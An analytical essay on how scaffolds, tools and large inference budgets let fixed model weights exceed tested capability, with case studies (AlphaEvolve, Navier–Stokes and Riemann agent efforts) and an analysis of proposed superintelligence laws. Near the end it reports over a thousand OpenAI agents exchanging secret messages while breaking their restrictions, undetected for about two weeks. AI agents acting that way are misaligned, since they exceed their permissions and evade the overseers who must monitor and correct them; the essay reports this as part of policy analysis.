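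A regulator could allow for this by setting the training compute threshold lower. If later gains never exceeded a factor of ten, a regulator who wanted to prevent performance typical of $10^{26}$ operations could set it at $10^{25}$. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar safety buffer for tests of dangerous abilities. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) instead propose converting unusually heavy inference into training compute and adding it to the total. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute, after which performance usually levels off. In mathematics and programming it keeps rising, and 100,000 to a million times the inference compute has the same effect as 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

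A buffer large enough for mathematics and programming would therefore lower a limit of $10^{26}$ to between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$. Pistillo and Villalobos count hundreds of models above $10^{23}$ and more above $10^{22}$, and doubt regulators could monitor the inference compute of them all. Nobody has established an upper bound on the combined gain from all methods, a problem Davidson and colleagues listed as open in 2023.

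## Evidence from systems in use

Developers who want the best possible result combine a strong model with an elaborate scaffold, tools, a large budget and often expert help. Such systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But their developers rarely ran the model alone for comparison, so outsiders have to infer from partial evidence how much the model contributed.

### Breeding programs with AlphaEvolve

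Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs through a process similar to selective breeding (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a basic program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. The scaffold picks a program from its database, adds a few others as sources of ideas, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. The model replies with edits to particular lines. The scaffold applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores it with its score, so that later prompts can build on it. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one approach.

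AlphaEvolve used two models, whose weights stayed fixed during the search. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The new method also works on blocks of larger matrices, where the savings compound, so for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google Cloud also lists practical results, including a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide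 computing resources and faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Gemini found the 48-multiplication method by improving a search program rather than writing the method out directly. It started with a standard program that searches for such methods numerically, and 15 rounds of edits produced a much better one, which found the method when run. On many of the other problems, each new program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Much of the searching was therefore ordinary computation, which a model on its own cannot run.

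People also contributed to AlphaEvolve's results. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, though the 4 × 4 result didn't need this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts worked for many months to find the goals and constraints that would guide the system to valid solutions.

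Novikov and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison in their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They ran these on matrix multiplication and on the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one variant, the scaffold gave the model the same starting program every time, so later programs couldn't build on earlier ones. Other variants removed background information from the prompt, allowed edits to only part of the program, or used only a small model. Each change made the results worse. Building on earlier programs therefore improves results beyond repeated sampling, and a stronger model improves them within the same scaffold. But every variant kept the evaluator, so the ablations don't measure what the models would achieve without one.

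AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from small models, and larger models did not improve its results. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and its results improve with stronger models. Its prompts contain much more information than FunSearch's, and it can edit whole files instead of single functions. These differences may let a stronger model use more of its abilities.

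Results also depend on the details of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With matching configurations and budgets, it also beat the open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems.

### Aletheia and other research agents

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the candidates, which rules out most proofs. Aletheia, presented by Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2026, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It uses an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system that already uses a lot of inference compute on each answer. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes and a reviser corrects them. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this cycle repeats until the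 conclusion seems reliable. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that Aletheia also searches the research literature. This design resembles Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline with retrieval added.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia resolved four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help, and a generalised version of another with human collaborators. Aletheia also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research. Those answers had not yet been published, so Aletheia could not have found them through its literature search.

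The FirstProof score doesn't show how many of the six problems Deep Think could have solved without the loop. Even running Deep Think alone would not test the bare model, because some of the extra inference compute is built into Deep Think.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a mathematician's account of work with several agents, provides a more direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra failed to prove the Hartshorne conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, even with guidance from an expert. Pharos, an agent that runs on the same model, found a new proof in 20 hours without human help. This suggests that a scaffold can sometimes contribute more than an expert. But the comparison covers only one problem, which already had a proof, and Pharos may have used far more computing than the guided attempt.

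Some of the benefit of a scaffold may come from making the model keep trying. In July 2026, OpenAI released the prompt for ChatGPT's proof of a 50-year-old conjecture. The prompt told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says most of the prompt was there to get the model "to actually put in the effort".

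### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth \$1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it.

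OpenAI's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

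The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. This is similar to the 10 million that McFadyen and colleagues allowed for one attempt at a FrontierMath problem. The number of agents working together was more unusual than how much each one wrote. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost \$15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost \$6.5 million.

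According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard of his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and adopted their method, but OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI was still training the model and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the effort, so the result does not show what a system can do with fixed weights. OpenAI describes the new model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and began the project partly because the model's performance had jumped. OpenAI did not report what one agent could do alone, or whether 10,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra would also have succeeded.

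A formal proof checker may also have contributed less to the discovery than the final Lean proof suggests. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents found the solution before the formalisation began, so they probably relied mainly on their own reviews of written arguments. The Lean check then established that the theorem was true, but it does not necessarily confirm the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper that found that the written and Lean proofs don't correspond.

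### The Riemann hypothesis and its human guide

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the values at which a certain function equals zero. These values determine how closely the number of primes below a given size follows a smooth curve. In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. The model was an unreleased one, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

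Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes who did what. Alpöge had started to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of surprising contributions. For example, it set the length of a chain of mathematical constructions at the centre of the proof to the square root of the length of the sum under study. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

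Alpöge's guidance was therefore one of the system's inputs, and very few people could have provided it. Unlike the strategy in MAKER's prompts, it came from someone who did not know the solution in advance. But a regulator who gave the same weights and scaffold to an ordinary tester might never have seen the result. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Expert guidance is not necessary for every new result, though one prompt can still start a large system with many agents.

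An earlier attempt suggests what Claude could do without an expert. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. This produced a new lower bound related to the hypothesis, but not a proof. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total, about one four-thousandth of the number in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. The later proof had an expert guide, but it may also have had a better model and a larger budget, so the difference in outcomes can't be attributed to Alpöge alone.

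The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge put the written versions at more than 250,000 pages. Dozens of people checked it by compiling the code rather than reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent programs confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and that several proof checkers accepted every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

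### Selected successes and missing comparisons

Failures usually don't make news, so a list of famous results says little about how often such systems succeed. OpenAI ran its agents on all six open Millennium problems (the count is from Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*) and a few others. More than half of the output tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and that work solved the Euler problem but none of the other five Millennium problems. One in six is not a fair success rate, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems when Navier–Stokes looked more promising. The results for AlphaEvolve and for Aletheia on FirstProof are more informative because they include the number of problems attempted.

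Outsiders can't repeat the Navier–Stokes or Riemann work with other scaffolds, because the models were unreleased. Neither announcement included a run of the model alone for comparison. Such a run would probably have failed, but we would have learned little from the failure, since a proof on this scale may not fit into one answer. A better experiment would run the same weights with 1, 100 and 10,000 agents, keeping the total number of tokens the same. A second set of runs could put GPT-6 Astra in the same system. Together, these experiments would help separate the effects of coordination, extra compute and better weights.

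AlphaEvolve discovered new mathematics with fixed weights, and even without these experiments, its ablations show that the loop contributed. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results show what the strongest models can do in large systems or with expert help, but they are much weaker evidence that a scaffold could have given older models the same abilities.

### An olympiad system without a proof checker

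Mathematics may also be an unusually favorable subject because it has proof checkers. Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the abilities behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need experiments done by hand.

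Large systems can stall even within mathematics when they have no formal checker. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the team entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of which had extra training in writing and judging proofs. The models worked only in ordinary language, with no internet access or other tools.

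The system first generated 384 attempts at each problem. The two specially trained versions then judged every proof 16 times in total, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks every time. If no proof passed, the models revised the best ones in response to the criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The system used another 48 judgments of each finalist to choose which proof to submit.

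The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. It had settled on all six submissions within 100 minutes, after about 707 million tokens. The full run used 2.31 billion tokens, but the extra 1.6 billion did not improve any submission.

The verifiers estimated the total score at about 32 points, which was two points off, and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards made the same error. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot, so adding more model judges might not have helped. But this error can't be the main reason the search stalled, because the verifiers had mostly recognised that the last two solutions were incomplete and the models couldn't find complete ones.

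The model's weights seem to have been one of the system's limits. In development tests, doubling the number of attempts by one version of the model helped little, while a second version with different weights solved problems that the first couldn't. Moshkov and colleagues also let the system keep running after the contest deadline. With another 610 million tokens, it found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave the new solution 4 of 7 points. The system's solution to Problem 3 did not improve.

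## Whether a system could cross a superintelligence threshold without new training

Building a larger system around fixed weights sometimes improves results a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. AlphaEvolve broke mathematical records without any change to its weights, while Nvidia's olympiad system used 1.6 billion extra tokens without improving a single submission. Under a law that prohibits superintelligence, a regulator might approve weights that test below the threshold, and an operator might then cross it by building a larger system around them.

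### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. A capability threshold is a level of performance on some set of tasks.
2. Performance depends on the whole system and not only on the weights.
3. The test runs the weights at one low setting of scaffold, tools and budget.
4. Someone may later run the same weights at a higher setting.
5. The higher setting improves performance by at least the distance between the tested result and the threshold.

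If all five are true, a model can pass the test although a system built on it is over the line. With $s_0$ for the test's setting, $s_1$ for the operator's and $L$ for the threshold,

$$C(\text{weights}, s_0) < L \le C(\text{weights}, s_1)$$

The weights are the same on both sides, so no training has taken place.

A regulator can deny premise 1 by defining the threshold as something other than performance. MIRI's proposed limit on training runs is an example, since no scaffold can change how much compute went into training. But such a limit is meant to prevent a level of performance that an operator may reach anyway. Someone could also argue, in the spirit of Hendrycks and colleagues, that only the model's own abilities should count. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence but less so for a safety rule, because a system that needs a search engine to attack a power grid is as dangerous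 as one that can do it from memory.

METR did not find a gain from Claude Code, Codex or a fourfold budget, which is the best evidence against premise 2, that performance depends on the whole system. However, AISI found that newer models gained substantially from bigger budgets on cybersecurity tasks. The premise therefore seems true for some models and tasks and nearly false for others.

Premise 3 says that the test uses a low setting, meaning low compared with what operators use later. Careful evaluators can deny this premise because they can raise the budget and improve the scaffold, but operators may still go further. AISI's limit of 50 million tokens is generous by current standards, yet OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used 2,600 times as many in output alone. Engineers may also invent a better scaffold after the test.

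A developer may deny premise 4 by replying that it controls access to the model and will cap everyone's budget. This could work if only the developer can run the weights and it keeps to its own cap, but not if anyone can download the weights or if the developer itself wants the result.

Premise 5 is about the size of the gain, which has to be checked separately for each threshold. Measurements exist for some thresholds well below superintelligence.

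### A line at eight-hour tasks

Suppose a rule prohibits AI that succeeds 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take an expert eight hours. AISI estimated that, at that success rate, the most capable models could complete tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator who tested with the smaller budget would place the models at a quarter of the threshold, even though an operator using the larger budget would be well above it.

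The crossing point lies somewhere between the two budgets. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is $\ln 7/\ln 20$, or about 0.65, and the horizon in hours with $B$ million tokens is

$$H(B) = 2\left(\frac{B}{2.5}\right)^{0.65}$$

This reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens. AISI's runs, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, cost at most \$60 each, so an operator could cross the eight-hour threshold for less than \$60 per task.

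The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI used. The example still holds if the figure is somewhat too high, since the system crosses the line as long as the larger budget multiplies the horizon by at least four. If the factor were three, the system would reach only six hours, and the small test would have correctly placed it below the line.

More generally, let $g$ be the factor by which the operator's setting extends the horizon. The test wrongly passes any model whose tested horizon is at least $L/g$ but below the line $L$. If $g$ is seven and $L$ is eight hours, this range starts at about 70 minutes. If tested horizons doubled every six months, the best models would stay in the range for about 17 months.

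A new generation of models could skip the range only if it multiplied the tested horizon by more than $g$. If every generation improves by a smaller factor, the last one to test below the threshold must fall inside the range. So when developers approach a threshold gradually, some system will be able to cross it before any model does when tested alone. This could matter later even if today's weights are far from superintelligence, but it requires $g$ to be greater than 1 on the tasks that determine whether an AI has crossed the threshold.

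### Why superintelligence is further away

The eight-hour threshold is on a single scale, in a field where extra compute helps. A superintelligence threshold covers nearly all cognitive work, and the gains from larger systems vary greatly by type of work. In the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues, far larger compute budgets than usual added about 12 points on FrontierMath and almost nothing on HealthBench.

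Suppose the threshold is outperforming experts in more than half of 100 kinds of work, and the bare model already does so in 35. Reliable ways to check answers exist for 45 kinds, including 30 of those 35. Even if a scaffold raised the system above experts in all 45, that would add only 15 kinds, for a total of 50, which is not more than half. The system could therefore improve enormously in mathematics and programming and still not cross the threshold.

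Under the formula above, a task that would take an expert 2,000 hours, or about a year, would need roughly 100 billion tokens. At AISI's highest cost per token, that would be about \$125,000. An operator could afford this, but the formula comes from two measurements, and nobody has shown that it holds for tasks of even several weeks. A system that completed a year of expert work would also only have matched an expert, so whether it counts as superintelligent depends on what kind of superiority the threshold requires.

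### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

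More compute can make a model faster at work it can already do. In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild a program that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the model was 6 to 49 times as fast. But a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense must be able to do everything a person can, and more speed doesn't help with jobs the model can't do at all.

Running more copies increases the number of workers just as directly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that shortly after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Current systems already come close to this scale if measured only by hours worked. If each of the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had worked for the full 88 hours, their total would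 equal about 440 years of full-time work by one person.

How much the numbers help depends on whether the work divides. If a fraction $q$ of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits the speed of $n$ agents relative to one agent to

$$\frac{1}{q+(1-q)/n}$$

If 5% of the job must happen in order, 10,000 agents finish it only about 20 times as fast as one.

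It is less clear that speed or numbers can produce quality. In Bostrom's example, a solitary genius can write a literary masterpiece that a building full of hacks might never produce. He also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A large collective might therefore design a smarter AI, but it would probably do so by training new weights, which a regulator could test if the developer submitted them.

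### Whether a scaffold can supply quality

A scaffold improves on a model's usual answers mainly by selecting among its attempts, which requires a verifier. Suppose a model has an idea beyond the reach of any human expert once in 100,000 attempts. A verifier that wrongly accepted only one bad idea in 1,000 would be excellent by most standards, but about 99% of the ideas it accepted would still be bad. For 90% of the accepted ideas to be good, the verifier could wrongly accept only about one bad idea in a million. In most fields, the only available judges are people, who may not understand such an idea, and other models, which may share the first model's blind spots.

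Cost is another obstacle. Using 10,000 times as much compute is about 13 doublings. That would add 72 percentage points to the success rate if each doubling helped as much as in AISI's cybersecurity example, but only 4 if each helped as little as McFadyen and colleagues found with the highest budgets on SWE-Bench Pro. An operator who has already spent millions of dollars on one task can't multiply the budget by 10,000 again.

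Fixed weights also can't improve with practice. AlphaGo Zero became strong because each round of training gave its search a better network to start from. With fixed weights, the process would have stopped after one round. An agent can keep notes, but the judgment a researcher develops over years in a new field is very hard to write down.

However, AlphaGo Zero is also the best example on the other side. With no change to the trained weights, search raised its Elo rating by more than 2,000 points, from roughly professional strength to well above the best human players. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,000 points means that in games against the complete system, the network alone should expect to score

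$$\frac{1}{1+10^{2000/400}}$$

or about one win in 100,000 games. A human opponent would call this a difference in quality, even though the system achieved it by examining more positions. The line between speed and quality may therefore be less sharp than Bostrom's categories suggest, at least where a system can reliably tell good ideas from bad ones.

People may be another example. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, yet people with writing, instruments and large organisations can do things that none of their ancestors could. A scaffold can provide stored text, better tools and division of labour, which make up much of that advantage. But people also spend years learning to use these things, which changes their brains, so the comparison supports the case for further training at least as much as the case for scaffolding.

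The lack of lasting learning may matter less than it seems. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, which are separable in practice. A system that already outperforms people would have crossed a performance threshold even if it never learned anything else. A system can also store what it learns outside its weights, as AlphaEvolve did by building on the programs in its database. It might also improve its own scaffold, although GPT-5 mini did worse than human designers when Hao and colleagues had it try.

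The two sides rely on evidence from different kinds of work. Results in Go and in the search for faster algorithms can be checked reliably with little computation, and systems with fixed weights have surpassed the best human results in both. There is no comparable evidence for medicine, law or business strategy. Scaffolding alone therefore seems unlikely to turn a model that is far below human level in many fields into a general superintelligence. This is more plausible for a model that falls short in only a few fields, because a tool or a larger inference budget might supply what it lacks.

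### The Sanders–Casar bill

Where a law sets its threshold may matter as much as what scaffolds can do. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and they introduced it on September 23. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" cognitive abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

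Small differences in wording change the threshold considerably. A press release from the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher standard than matching it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced bill's standard as beating human performance in most domains or tasks. The imaginary system that outperformed experts in 50 of 100 kinds of work would surely cover "a broad range" but fall just short of "most".

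Fortune and Stan both describe the introduced bill's definition without mentioning easily modifiable systems, so the final text may not include that clause. The clause is still worth examining because it is the most direct attempt in these proposals to cover what a system could become.

Adding a scaffold clearly modifies the system if "system" means the whole product. If it means only the model, a company could argue that a scaffold uses the model without modifying it, much as Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was separate from its database. The wording would arguably apply on either reading, because if a scaffold or a larger budget doesn't modify the system, the unmodified system already exhibits the capability whenever someone runs it with that scaffold or budget. The company's remaining defence would be that the capability belongs to the combination, which somebody else put together.

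The word "easily" would probably cause more trouble. Raising a token budget is easy, and so is changing the two settings that OpenAI changed for ARC-AGI-3, which are available to any customer. But mathematicians spent many months finding goals and constraints for AlphaEvolve. Read literally, "easily" applies to making the change and not to running the result, so a modification could be easy even if each answer were extremely expensive. For example, an operator might use existing software to set up 10,000 agents in an afternoon and then spend millions of dollars running them.

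What counts as easy also changes over time. A scaffold may take experts a year to invent, but once they publish it, anyone can download it in minutes. Weights that were legal when a company released them could therefore become illegal because someone else published a scaffold, and the company could not have tested for this in advance. The clause would also cover cheap fine-tuning, so a court could give it practical effect without deciding that it applies to scaffolds.

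The definition refers to performance without specifying how the system achieves it. A system that did ordinary professional work in most fields 50 times as fast as people do would arguably exceed human cognitive performance, even if a good professional could have produced any one of its answers. On that reading, working faster or in greater numbers would be enough to cross the legal threshold, and the dispute about quality would not matter. If a court compared only the quality of the answers, the threshold would be much harder to reach.

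The bill also sets a much lower threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the capacities to deceive people and to self-modify, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would also cover systems that a company deploys only internally.

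A scaffold could supply some of these characteristics without any new training. An agent that can edit its own scaffold is modifying its own functions, at least on a broad reading, and even the notes that Claude Code keeps for later sessions might count. The same model would show neither ability if tested without tools. Automating research also requires running experiments, which a bare model can't do. The gap between model and system is therefore already a practical problem at this lower threshold.

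Reason objects that the bill would prohibit AI that companies already use, because its sponsors have said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the precursor rule, which is the strictest part of the bill, would apply long before anyone had to decide whether a scaffold had created a superintelligence. The sponsors may want that, but it means the rule doesn't depend on identifying superintelligence.

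According to Stan, a separate provision of the bill would pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new federal department has staff and clear rules. The pause would not apply to a scaffold around a model trained with less compute, though the capability rules still would.

### S. 2938

Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI for dangerous behavior, with fines of at least \$1 million a day for companies that don't comply, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill applies to systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to a CongressDocket summary. It also defines superintelligence by capabilities, including operating autonomously for long periods and exceeding human cognitive performance.

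A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. The bill's text, as congress.wiki reproduces it, defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A scaffold is a program, so a complete agent could qualify as a system. But adding a scaffold doesn't add training operations, so an agent built on a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would stay below the trigger for testing even if it met the bill's definition of superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar pause, with its limit of $10^{25}$ operations, would cover the same model.

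The bill's definition of computing power includes the resources used to deploy and run models, but the trigger counts only training. The Secretary of Energy could later propose a new definition of an advanced system that adds other criteria, which Congress would have to approve.

For models above the trigger, the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system. That test depends on how large a change is, whereas the word "easily" in the Sanders–Casar summary refers to how little effort a change takes. For example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Anyone could easily make that change, but a court might not call it a substantial modification unless it looked at the effect on performance.

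### OpenAI's call for limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, the proposal does not try to keep AI below superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

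The proposal gives no number for the first limit, and it doesn't name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The criticism is fair on enforcement, but OpenAI does suggest a measure, perplexity, and that choice matters a great deal for systems.

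Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. According to Constantin, OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ".

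The usual perplexity calculation doesn't involve a scaffold, tools or an inference budget, so it tests only the model's weights. GPT-6 Astra has the same perplexity on a given text whether it scores 62.7% or 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Running 10,000 agents on the same weights instead of one doesn't change the perplexity either. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore allow any gain that an operator could get without new training.

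Such a limit would be practical because a developer can calculate perplexity with little compute and without searching for the best scaffold, and because perplexity is a continuous scale instead of a score that stops at 100%. But OpenAI wants limits relative to people, and perplexity doesn't directly compare a model's work with a person's. Someone would still have to determine what level of performance corresponds to each perplexity, and that would depend on the systems people can build around the weights.

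Another element of OpenAI's proposal does depend on the system. Constantin reports that, under the proposal, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring one agent is much easier than monitoring thousands that send each other messages. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while breaking the restrictions on them, and according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. A test of whether people could monitor a single copy of the model would not have shown whether they could monitor all of those agents together.

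## How a test or a rule could cover the whole system

A regulator can estimate more accurately what operators could do with a set of weights by testing those weights in better systems. Nobody can test every possible system, so the regulator also needs to allow for what the tests miss. Another option is to limit how much computing power anyone may use to run AI.

### Testing with better scaffolds and larger budgets

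In July 2025, the AI Security Institute described the protocol its researchers follow in elicitation experiments. They choose a baseline, run a pilot, fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report both successful and failed methods so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also consider who might misuse the model, because attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. The Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

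More effort can also make a score too high, because a tester who keeps adjusting a scaffold may fit it to the particular tasks in the test. To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers divide their tasks into three sets. They explore with two to five tasks, tune prompts and settings on 70–80%, and calculate the final score from the remaining 20–30%. With 100 tasks, the final score may therefore rest on only 25. At a success rate near 50%, its margin of error is about 20 percentage points, which is often too wide to place a model above or below a threshold. (The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.)

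Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act, and those that sign commit to strong elicitation. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, applies to the most advanced models, not to systems. But under one of its recitals, developers should consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

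The Code's methods for this include adapting the scaffold, tools and inference compute used in tests, and fine-tuning the model. The tests must at least match the elicitation skills of people likely to misuse the model, and the systems in which the developer expects others to use it. If a developer knows that a similar model already runs in a certain kind of agent, and can't rule out the same use for its own model, the tests must cover that kind of agent.

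Such tests are slow. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, and a single run in MirrorCode took 19 days. Attackers may have more time. The Code's separate rules on securing weights describe an outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. A test team would struggle to match such an attacker's work in 20 business days.

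Testers can't test a scaffold that doesn't exist yet, however much time they have. If a model fails 300 independent attempts in one scaffold, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate there is below about 1%, but that limit may not hold in another scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored nearly twice as high on CORE-Bench in Codex as in CORE-Agent, and a tester with only CORE-Agent could not have calculated the higher score.

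### Setting the test line below the real one

A regulator can allow for unknown scaffolds by requiring models to stay some distance below the real threshold. Developers who sign the Code must apply such a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must cover later improvements in capability, tests that missed some of the model's ability, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so each developer chooses its own and must explain the choice to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary.

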